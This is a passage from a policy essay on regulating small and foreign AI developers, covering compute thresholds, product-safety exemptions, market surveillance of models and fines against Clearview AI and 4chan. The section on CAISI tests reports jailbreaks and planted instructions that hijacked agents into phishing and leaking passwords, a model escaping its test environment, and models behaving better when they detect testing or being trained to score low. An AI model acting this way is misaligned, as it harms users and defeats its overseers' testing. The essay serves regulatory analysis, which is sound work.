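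Both effects are real, but recent evidence suggests the second is already a serious problem. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some had used far fewer, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. He said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

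According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure also covers the later stages of training. That matters because California counts those stages. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still be above the limit, and guessed that Mythos and Fable were.

SB 53 requires transparency reports and incident reports only for frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. By Anthropic's figures, California could not have required either report for most of this year's Claude models. McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold alone also left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. He is less well placed to judge that case, because the models were OpenAI's and he acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute its competitors use.

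The Reason Foundation assumed that training efficiency doubles about every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when SB 53 became law in September 2025 would need half as many by January 2027 and a tenth as many by early 2030. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the 10^26 limit is failing much sooner than that.

It does not show that small firms can build such models. Anthropic is one of the richest AI companies and believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. A twelve-person firm using the same amount of computation would probably get a weaker model today. But training methods spread through papers and departing staff, and a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, so officials should expect the Toronto example to become more realistic each year.

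Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the American limit to 10^25 operations, the EU's figure. McCandlish says this would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that it would hurt smaller developers. In October he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November he added that the proposed limit was about 1/100 of the 10^27 operations he associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

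Four days later, Anthropic's figures undercut that comparison, at least for Claude. Sacks's argument about the future is stronger. Training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million today, which only a well-funded startup can afford, but the price will fall. How heavy the burden would be depends on what the law requires of a firm that crosses the limit, and Sacks has a good point if the law requires everything of that firm that it requires of OpenAI.

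### Capability tests, company rules and designation

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it must consider that developers should be able to tell early, preferably before training, whether the law covers them, that the test should be simple, and that outsiders should be able to verify the result.

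Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on outside verification, because laboratories usually keep secret how much they use, as the wrong guesses about Claude show. No alternative does well on all the criteria.

**Capability tests** would apply duties to any model that can do certain dangerous things, whoever made it. This is the most direct of the three approaches, and the only one that would cover the Toronto model because of what it can do. But a developer would learn whether the law applies only after training the model and paying for the test.

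Good tests are also expensive. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare their success. A small firm could not afford to run such a test for every release. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expect.

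Cheaper tests have a different weakness. A model that fails an easy test is probably harmless in that respect, but a pass doesn't show how capable the model is beyond the level tested. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, argues that few existing tests are still hard enough to show that a leading model *can't* do something dangerous. This is a grave problem for the strongest models but less serious for small developers, since many of their models are still weak enough to fail.

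Kaplan's article discusses an even cheaper measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories use loss to help set common limits. Loss tracks a model's ability more closely than compute does. But Kaplan notes that it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. If a small firm took an existing model and improved only that stage, the pretraining loss would not change.

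Regulators could place duties on a whole company once it is large or advanced enough. They would not have to count operations for each model, and they could also examine unreleased models. A new California bill takes this approach, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can spend on AI that improves itself, and would let the state's emergency services office adjust the caps every quarter. The bill would presumably cover Anthropic whatever compute its Claude models used, but it would not cover small developers or the sixth-fastest laboratory.

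**Designation** lets an authority name a particular model or developer. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers factors including the model's abilities, its number of users and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. If its model were designated, the Toronto firm would owe the same safety duties as Google.

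Designation can correct a bad limit with one decision, but somebody has to notice the model first, and the AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. It is also unpredictable for developers, who could receive the full set of duties months after release. California's legislators considered a similar approach, but removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, according to the Assembly's 2025 analysis. Only a new statute can now change the definitions.

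*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the design choices that will shape the law for years. California's government may be moving away from covering only the largest. In November 2026 it published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Duties for all companies would need to be light enough for a firm of twelve people to meet, a problem product safety regulators have already faced.

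### What product safety did for small producers

In 2007 American companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which required independent laboratories to test children's products before sale, with no exemption for small makers. Someone carving a few hundred wooden trains had to pay for much the same tests as Mattel, but had to spread the cost over far fewer toys.

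Craft makers protested, and in 2011 Congress amended the law. It now defines a small-batch manufacturer as one with at most $1 million a year in revenue from consumer products, a limit that rises with inflation. If the manufacturer registers with the Consumer Product Safety Commission, it can skip independent laboratory testing for certain rules, including the limits on lead in a toy's materials and on some plastic softeners. The exemption covers only products of which it made no more than 7,500 units in the previous year.

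Congress kept outside testing for the worst hazards. Even the smallest maker must have a laboratory check for lead paint and for small parts that could choke a child, and must have cribs and pacifiers tested too. The exemption removed some of the required testing, but every maker must still meet the safety limits and certify that its products do. There seems to be no public estimate of how many unsafe toys have reached children because of the exemption.

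The EU's packaging rules have followed a similar path in a few months. Since August 2026, producers that sell into another member state have had to appoint an authorised representative there, so that somebody pays to deal with the packaging waste. The duty applied to producers of any size. A small online shop could in theory have needed 26 representatives, according to News.at's *EU kippt umstrittene Pflicht für kleine Online-Händler* (2026). Some small German traders said they would ship to fewer countries, though nobody knows how many did.

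On 1 December, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed to drop the duty for EU firms that send less than one tonne of packaging a year into the other country. The exemption would last until 1 January 2032 unless wider rules replace it sooner (The Brussels Times, *EU suspends packaging producer rules for small players until 2032*, 2026). Parliament had wanted it to run until 2035 (Packaging Europe, *EU Parliament votes to exempt small businesses from representative rules until 2035*, 2026). Both institutions still have to formally approve the deal.

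The negotiators kept many of the requirements. Firms based outside the EU must still appoint representatives, whatever their size. A producer that breaks its duties can lose the exemption, and rules such as the limits on harmful substances in packaging have not changed. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much packaging the exemption will free from payment, and it's too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

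Both exemptions work because small quantities limit the harm. A firm that ships half a tonne of cardboard causes little waste, and a dangerous toy made in a batch of 500 can reach only a few hundred children. A small AI developer's model can still cause widespread harm, because a developer with twelve staff can serve a million users and anyone can copy published weights any number of times. A size limit alone is therefore a worse guide to risk for AI than it was for toys.

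Two features of the toy rules do carry over to AI. Toy makers had to register to be exempt from some tests, so the authority knew who was using the exemption. They still had to test for the hazards most likely to kill a child.

### Four steps for small developers

The steps below apply that approach to AI. They would start at the EU's general-purpose threshold of 10^23 operations, which covers serious developers but leaves out most students and hobbyists. The costs in the first three rows are rough estimates because there seem to be no published figures for small AI developers.

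| Step | Who | Duty | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify yourself | Anyone placing a model above 10^23 operations on the market | Give a legal name, a contact who answers, and a list of models | A few hours a year, plus a representative's fee for foreign firms |
| 2. Report serious incidents | The same | Send a short report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Almost nothing in a year without incidents |
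| 3. Pass a short standard test | The same, for each major new model | Run a fixed set of questions and tasks on the gravest risks | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars |
| 4. Document and test fully | Models that do too well on the dangerous tasks in step 3, and all models above the compute limit | The safety duties that large developers already have | From about 9,000 euros to several hundred thousand |

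Identification comes first because every other step requires someone to contact. The packaging dispute suggests keeping costs down by requiring one representative for the whole territory, as the AI Act already allows, instead of one for each country. The EU negotiators' decision to keep the duty for foreign firms also makes sense for AI, since foreign firms without a contact are the hardest to reach.

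**Incident reports** give the authority information that tests can't, because they describe what happened to real users. The deadlines in the table are California's. The state's recent recommendations would also widen what companies must report. A reporting duty for small firms would need that wider scope to be useful, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a small developer's first serious incident will probably be well below that.

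The short test sorts models by what they can do, as size limits do now. Suppose it has 1,000 questions, the model answers each ten times, and an answer averages 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text). At $10 per million tokens, the run costs $200. Longer tasks, in which the model must break into a practice computer, could cost a hundred times as much, but $20,000 is still cheap compared with a $7 million training run. China's question test for public chatbots has no exemption for small providers, so the idea is workable, although that test mostly covers content.

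Someone other than the developer should also run the test. California's recent SB 813 and AB 1405 create a framework for independent verification bodies and a state register of AI auditors, which could supply outside testers for small firms. A bigger problem is that a weak score might only reflect poor testing, or a developer training the model to do badly. The authority would therefore have to change the questions often and retest some models itself.

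The only published estimates of what full documentation costs are for a different group, makers of high-risk products under the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal put compliance at 6,000 to 7,000 euros for a typical system worth 170,000 euros, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros for verification. The study behind the proposal estimated that a firm without a quality management system would pay 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set one up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, claimed that a small firm could pay up to 400,000 euros in all. None of these figures includes a trial like the one with novices, so a firm whose model needs one could pay more.

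For the Toronto firm, even the think tank's figure would be about 7% of what it spent on computing. The firm would have to pay this significant cost only because its model had proved able to help with malware. A similar firm whose model did poorly on the dangerous tasks would stop at step 3, after spending a few days and perhaps a few thousand dollars.

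## Finding and testing models on the market

The short standard test for small developers needs an outside tester, and authorities that police ordinary products have long done their own testing. In market surveillance, public authorities check products already on sale and issue orders based on what they find. An inspector can buy a toy and take it apart without the maker's help, and an official can test an AI model in much the same way if anyone can subscribe to it or download it.

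### How inspectors check a product

Take baby sleeping bags, which can suffocate a child who slips down through too wide a neck opening. A national authority would usually go through these steps:

1. Gather leads. Parents complain, hospitals report injuries, rival firms inform on each other, customs officers pass on what they find in parcels, and other countries send warnings.
2. Choose a sample. The authority can't test every sleeping bag, so it picks perhaps 40, mostly ones that look risky.
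3. Buy them without announcing itself. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets inspectors buy under a cover identity, so the seller can't send a specially made good one.
4. Check the papers. Inspectors look for the manufacturer's name and address, the warnings, and the documents behind the maker's claim that the bag is safe.
5. Test in a laboratory. Technicians measure the neck opening, pull at the fasteners and look for banned chemicals.
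6. Order a correction. Depending on the danger, the producer has to fix the bag, stop selling it or recall it from people's homes.
7. Alert other authorities, because a bag that is illegal in Ireland is probably also on sale in Portugal.
8. Check that the bag stays off sale, since traders sometimes list the same product again.

An inspector can read dozens of product pages in a day, but a laboratory may need weeks to test one batch, so authorities check the paperwork for many products and test the physical safety of few.

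### Alerts, crawlers and sweeps in the EU

EU countries share what they find through Safety Gate, an alert system for dangerous non-food products. National authorities posted 4,671 alerts in 2025, 13% more than in 2024 and the most since the system began in 2003, according to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026). They reported 5,794 follow-up actions, up 35%, such as withdrawing products, stopping them at the border and ordering marketplaces to remove listings. That is about 1.2 actions per alert in a system covering 30 countries, which suggests that many alerts lead to no recorded action in other countries, though many products are on sale in only a few.

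The Commission took the record number of alerts as a sign that the system is working better. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, took it as a sign that too many unsafe products reach buyers, in *EU must step up its efforts* (2026). The count doesn't show which of them is right, because it rises both when more dangerous products arrive and when inspectors look harder. It also depends on what is easy to find. Cosmetics made up 36% of the alerts, and almost eight in ten of those concerned one banned fragrance, BMCHA, which an inspector can often spot by reading the ingredients on the label.

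The Commission also runs a web crawler that searches for online offers of products already subject to an alert. The Commission reports that the crawler checked more than 1.6 million websites in 2025 and found over 20,800 such offers. It only finds products that somebody has already tested and reported, so it helps with the last step of the procedure but hardly at all with the first.

For new problems the EU has the sweep, in which many national authorities check one type of product online at the same time. The first ran from 1 April to 15 May 2025 and covered 1,741 offers of childcare articles on 47 marketplaces, as the European Commission's *Summary results of the first product safety sweep* describes. Inspectors made formal checks, reading each listing for the information that EU law requires:

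- 95% of listings identified the product properly;
- 68% gave full details of a responsible person, the business in the EU that answers for the product;
- 52% gave full details of the manufacturer.

Some of the responsible persons did not exist, and others did not know that a trader had named them. Sixteen listings offered products already recorded in Safety Gate as dangerous.

The authorities sent marketplaces 252 orders about dangerous products or missing information, and the marketplaces answered 200 of them (79%). The five largest platforms answered 74% and the smaller ones 88%. In ten cases, inspectors found an offer back on sale after a marketplace had removed it.

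The second sweep covered nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). Of the marketplaces, 91% had registered with Safety Gate and named a contact for authorities, up from 53% in the first sweep. Only 58% of the listings identified the manufacturer, the responsible person and the product. Authorities sent 560 orders.

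The 2025 summary has no combined figure for listings, but that figure can't have been above 52%, the share with full manufacturer details. Listings have therefore probably improved a little, although the two sweeps covered different products and marketplaces. Registration improved much more because a marketplace registers once, by filling in a form, while listings depend on many separate traders. Rules for AI developers are likely to have similar results. Officials could get most large companies to register within a year and still find much of the required information missing.

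### Why targeted checks can't give a failure rate

In October 2026 the European Commission announced that 82% of 83 safety shoe models had failed checks in eight countries, according to The Brussels Times' *Safety shoes failing EU rules spark recalls, bans, and fines* (2026). This failure rate doesn't show that four in five safety shoes in Europe are unsafe. Inspectors rarely choose at random, since their job is to find bad products, and the rate counts shoes with unclear instructions as well as shoes that let a nail through.

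Suppose a market has 1,000 kinds of sleeping bag and 100 of them are dangerous. Inspectors follow complaints and look for suspiciously cheap goods, which makes them nine times as likely to pick any given dangerous bag as any given safe one. Their sample then contains about as many dangerous bags as safe ones, so about half of it fails, although only a tenth of the kinds on the market are dangerous. Nobody can calculate the share of dangerous bags on the market from the failure rate without knowing how much more likely the inspectors were to pick them.

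The number of orders has a similar problem. Ireland's consumer authority issued 72 of the 252 orders in the first sweep, according to CCPC's *EU and Irish consumer authorities order the removal* (2025). Ireland has about 1% of the EU's people but issued 29% of the orders, which reflects the diligence of its inspectors more than the safety of baby sleeping bags in Ireland.

A random sample does support conclusions about the whole market, and it can be small if the aim is only to find out whether there is a problem. Suppose 10% of the AI models on a market would fail a given test. One random model has a 0.9 chance of passing, and 29 random models have a 0.9^29 chance of all passing, which is about 0.047. So 29 random picks have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. For a failure rate p, the number needed is

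n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

If only 1% of models fail, n is 299. If 10% fail but the test catches only half of those, the visible failure rate is 5% and n is 59.

If all 29 models pass, the authority can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of models on the market would fail that test. But a sample of 29 gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If three of the 29 fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Measuring a rate of around 10% to within three percentage points would take about 380 models. A short test with some longer tasks might cost roughly $20,000 a model, or $580,000 for 29 models and $7.6 million for 380.

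An authority with money for 50 tests could pick 29 models at random and 21 that it suspects are dangerous, and publish the two sets of results separately. The random tests would give ministers a representative picture of the market, and the targeted tests would catch more of the dangerous models.

### The same steps for AI models

| Step | What an authority would do with an AI model |
|---|---|
| Gather leads | Take complaints, incident reports and tips from staff; scan model hubs and app stores |
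| Choose a sample | Pick some models at random, weighted by use, and some on suspicion |
| Buy without announcing itself | Download the weights, or subscribe through an ordinary account |
| Check the papers | Compare the developer's published documents with what the law requires |
| Test | Run a fixed set of tasks, on its own computers where possible |
| Order a correction | Require a fix, a restriction or a withdrawal, if the law gives it that power |
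| Alert others | Send the results to other countries' authorities and to businesses that use the model |
| Check again | Rerun the failed tests with new questions; search for re-uploaded copies |

Model hubs are the easiest to scan, since each page normally lists the uploader, the number of recent downloads and often the model the uploader started from. A simple script could list every model above some number of downloads and set aside those that match a provider the authority already knows. App stores are harder to scan because an app's page names the company that sells the app but often not the provider of the model inside. The authority may have to ask the integrator, the business that built the model into the app.

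A business that has downloaded a model can run it without telling anyone. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

A random sample needs a list of models to draw from. If an authority picked 29 models at random from a large hub, it would mostly get abandoned experiments that nobody uses. Weighting the choice by downloads avoids that, but it gives a failure rate per download instead of per model. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because a popular app can download a model once and serve it to a million people.

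Complaints and tips can fill some of the gaps. The AI Office already has channels for both, much as the EU has a site where consumers report unsafe products. Staff tips are likely to matter more for AI than for toys, because a parent can see that a toy has broken, but a user can't tell that a model will help with a cyberattack without asking it to.

If a model's weights are public, the authority can download them and run the model on its own machines, where the developer can't watch the test or change the model during it. If the developer only sells access, the authority has to send its questions to the developer's computers. It should use an ordinary customer account and payment card, and spread the questions over several days, because a burst of questions about pathogens from a government address would reveal the test. The AI Office can demand access instead, but the provider then knows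 a test is coming.

The test computers also need to be secure, because an AI model, unlike a toy, could escape from the laboratory testing it. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a test environment during performance testing by an outside party and reached the open internet, according to a letter from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China.

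### Government tests without the developer's help

The best evidence that this works comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, a unit of the American standards agency NIST, which has since renamed it CAISSI. In May 2026 it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That list includes none of the Chinese developers CAISI has reported on, but it tested their models anyway, mostly by downloading them.

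In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and NIST published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common jailbreak, a form of words that gets round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, models that act on a user's behalf through tools such as email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they encountered. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords.

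When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, so that it couldn't pick the ones that made the model look bad. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was level with American models about two months old, but by CAISI's it was level with one about eight months old. Some of the gap came from tests that the public can't see. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of software repairs, V4 scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

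CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful of the reports for a regulator because it explains how to do the testing. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on servers it rented with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then tested what the model could do and what it would refuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten longer tasks that required building a working attack on a web browser's code.

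The American centre and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 real flaws in browser code, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never made the browser run the attacker's own code, which is the most serious result. The most capable American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

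The two institutes called these results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The tests were probably limited because Moonshot was not due to publish the weights until 27 July, four days after the results came out.

The K3 results appeared 7 days after the model's launch, the GLM-5.2 report is dated 22 days after launch, and an earlier report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came 36 days after launch. So a government unit with enough skill and computing power can test an uncooperative developer's model within weeks of its release. It can't test a model before release this way, and nobody has published a comparable government test of a small company's model or of the anonymous altered copies on Hugging Face.

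### Criticism of the American tests

Some of the criticism concerns political motives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 DeepSeek results by saying "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Hartford argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that NIST had turned open science into a security scare, and correctly pointed out that NIST's report contained no evidence of malicious code, back doors or stolen data in DeepSeek's models. But NIST's main security findings were about how easily an outsider can misuse or hijack the models, and they don't depend on whether DeepSeek meant any harm.

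A fairer objection is that CAISI doesn't always test models under the same conditions. In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, it ran American models with their developers' filters on and Chinese models without filters. CAISI's reason was that a business running the downloaded weights itself would have no filters either. The comparison is therefore right for that business but may be unfair to Z.ai's own paid service, which CAISI did not test and warned might give different results.

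CAISI also chose these models because they were Chinese, as the White House had instructed in its AI Action Plan. The sample was therefore targeted, and the results can't show that non-signatories in general, or even Chinese models in general, are less safe.

CAISI's limited independence is another weakness. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while a new executive order took effect. The GLM-5.2 and K3 reports came out the next month, so the pause was either short or incomplete. Khanna complained that the White House had removed one head of the centre after four days, that another had resigned after three months, and that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. The GLM-5.2 report has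 no such results, but the Kimi K2 Thinking report does. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that the American system for vetting models has little influence on outcomes.

A product safety authority that had to ask ministers before publishing a recall would have the same trouble. A developer would also have a good argument for challenging an order in court if the authority's minister had already announced that the developer's country makes bad products. Any body that tests models for enforcement needs a legal duty to publish its results, and it should run the same tests on domestic and foreign models.

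CAISI has no power to give orders, so its procedure ends with the test. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, it limited the most sensitive hacking features to approved security firms and added safeguards against malicious requests, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI had reported on GLM-5.2's weak refusals five weeks earlier. CAISI's report may have had some effect, but Z.ai also had reason to be careful because the new model was much better at hacking.

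### How a test can mislead

A model may change after testing. GLM-5.2 scored between 21% and 24% on ExploitBench in the government tests. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, which it built from the same base model and released two months later. The developer's figure may come from a different set-up, but the gap is so large that an official relying on the July report in September would have been badly out of date. A company that sells access can also change its model overnight under the same name. For downloaded weights, the authority can record a digital fingerprint of the files, which changes if anyone alters them. For a subscription service, it can only record the test date and test again.

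A language model can pick up on cues that it is being tested, such as an invented company or a question in the usual style of a benchmark, and behave better than usual even if its developer never intended it to. The best-known example of this problem in product regulation is Volkswagen's diesel cars. Their software detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, while on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. Testers can approximate a road test for a language model by hiding the dangerous request among realistic work and comparing the results with incident reports from real users, but neither method is reliable yet.

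Checking documents is also a poor substitute for testing how a product behaves. The two EU sweeps checked whether listings carried the right names and addresses, but a sleeping bag with a perfect listing can still suffocate a child. The AI Office's first requests for information have the same limit. Document checks are useful for choosing what to test. If a developer can't produce any documentation, its models should probably be among the first tested.

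A narrow test can also miss the problem. GLM-5.2 would have looked fairly safe if CAISI had asked only its 30 direct questions about hacking, because the failure appeared only in the longer tasks. The language of the test matters too. On politically sensitive subjects, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers to CAISI matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. An authority in Warsaw or Lisbon that relied on English tests might miss how a model answers in Polish or Portuguese.

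Poor technique can also make a model look weaker than it is. Without a short instruction that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores on the mathematics benchmarks fell by 5–10%. In a test of dangerous abilities, such an error can make a dangerous model look safe. Even careful testers get slightly different results. CAISI put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own report and at 24% in the joint report with the British two weeks later, without explaining the difference. A rule banning models that score above 23% would have allowed GLM-5.2 based on the first result and banned it based on the second.

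An authority that intends to act on its test results can guard against some of these errors by copying CAISI's better practices. It should fix the list of tests in advance and keep some of them secret, reproduce one of the developer's published scores before starting, run each task several times, and set the threshold for action well outside the normal variation between runs. It should also save the settings, every answer, and either the model's fingerprint or the date of access, because the developer will ask for them when it receives an order.

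## Acting against a foreign developer that does not answer

Delivering an order is harder when the developer has no office, staff or bank account in the territory. An authority can claim jurisdiction, serve notice, demand that the developer appoint a representative, impose a fine, try to collect it, and then restrict access to the product. European and Asian authorities have tried all of these steps on foreign technology companies since 2021. Determined companies have ignored almost every step with little consequence until an authority could cut off their users or income.

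### Claiming jurisdiction and serving notice

Most laws on digital services, including the EU's AI Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, apply according to where the users are. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers foreign companies that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour.

Clearview AI, a New York company that copied billions of photos of faces from the web so that police could search them, has contested this reach in the UK. The Information Commissioner, the British data protection authority, fined it more than £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal sided with the Commissioner on the main point, holding that collecting, sorting and storing images automatically can count as monitoring people's behaviour,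 as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. Clearview appealed again, and Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reported on the hearing in October 2026, where the two sides were still arguing about whether the Commissioner could impose the fine.

Jurisdiction should be easier to prove under the AI Act. The Act applies when a developer offers a model in the EU, which an official can show by opening an account. If the developer ignores the claim of jurisdiction, the only effect is that it loses its chance to contest it.

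The authority must then show that the firm received its papers. France's data protection authority got a signature for its summons to Clearview, but the company sent nobody to the hearing (CNIL, 2022). In Greece, delivery failed, according to Vlačihová's Czech report *60 miliard tváří*. Italy's regulator fined Clearview in 2022 and was still working with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2025 to notify the company officially, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined a pornography company £1 million. Many other companies seem to share its address in Belize, and the BBC asked whether it knew about the investigation, as Mondaq notes.

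A firm that ignores a notice can lose its right to appeal, as Clearview did in the Netherlands. But not responding may also help the firm later, because a foreign court asked to enforce a fine will usually want proof that the firm knew about the case.

### The authorised representative

Many product laws solve the notice problem by making a foreign producer appoint an authorised representative in the territory. Article 54 of the AI Act applies this to general-purpose models. Before placing a model on the EU market, a provider from outside the EU must give a written mandate to a person or company established there. The representative must:

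- check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, including the safety duties if they apply;
- keep the documentation and the provider's contact details for ten years after the model reaches the market;
- give the AI Office the information it needs to judge compliance, on a reasoned request;
- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model.

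The AI Office can write to the provider's representative in the EU instead of to the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

Under the EU AI Act, a foreign developer does not have to appoint an EU representative for a model released under a free and open licence with public weights, unless the model has systemic risk. So the EU may have no contact for the developers whose models are hardest to withdraw.

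Article 54 of the EU AI Act doesn't make a foreign provider's representative pay for the provider's breaches, and the fines for general-purpose models fall on providers. Similarly, in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), the English High Court refused to let a man sue a data protection representative over the conduct of the foreign company it represented. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets authorities hold the representative itself liable. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let injured people claim against a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative. No court has yet decided whether that includes a representative appointed under Article 54.

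A foreign provider that doesn't appoint a representative in the EU commits a separate breach. The Dutch data protection authority counted this among Clearview's violations, according to a summary from the European Data Protection Board. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to appoint a representative and fine it if it refuses, though a company that ignores other fines will presumably ignore this one too.

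A representative is often a small law or compliance firm that works for a fee and holds none of the provider's money, so having one saves the authority time but gives it nothing to seize. South Korea's privacy regulator sent questions to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025. The company named a local agent on 10 February and admitted four days later that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. This is weak evidence that the agent caused the cooperation, because a company that appoints one has usually already decided to answer.

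The duty to appoint a representative is probably most useful as a quick test. An official can find out in an afternoon whether a foreign developer has a representative, and can prove that it has none without laboratory testing. The official should also call the representative, since EU inspectors checking childcare products found that some of the responsible persons named in listings did not exist. A representative that shared liability for the developer's breaches would be more useful, because it would want to see the safety tests, or a deposit, before it signed. Small developers would then pay more for the service, and some might find nobody willing to represent them.

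### Fines that nobody collects

Four EU countries have fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million. Italy and Greece fined it €20 million each and the Netherlands €30.5 million. France fined it €20 million, then added €5.2 million when the company sent no evidence that it had deleted French people's data as ordered, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *France's DPA fines Clearview AI €5.2 million*. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, notes that Clearview ignored these decisions and did not challenge them. None of the four authorities is known to have collected any of the money.

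Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch fine "unenforceable" (Claims Journal, *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog*, 2024), and so far he has been right. European authorities cannot seize property in the United States. A 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board warned that many countries do not enforce foreign regulators' fines without a specific treaty, according to the Greek investigative outlet Solomon (2025).

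Ofcom's dispute with 4chan, an American discussion board, has gone much the same way. In April 2025 Ofcom demanded a copy of the site's assessment of illegal content. It fined 4chan £20,000 in October for not answering, and daily penalties added £6,000. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) lists another £520,000 in fines imposed in March 2026, mostly for having no age checks on pornography, and further daily penalties of £800 until June at the latest. The total could reach £594,000. When Ofcom sent payment details, 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

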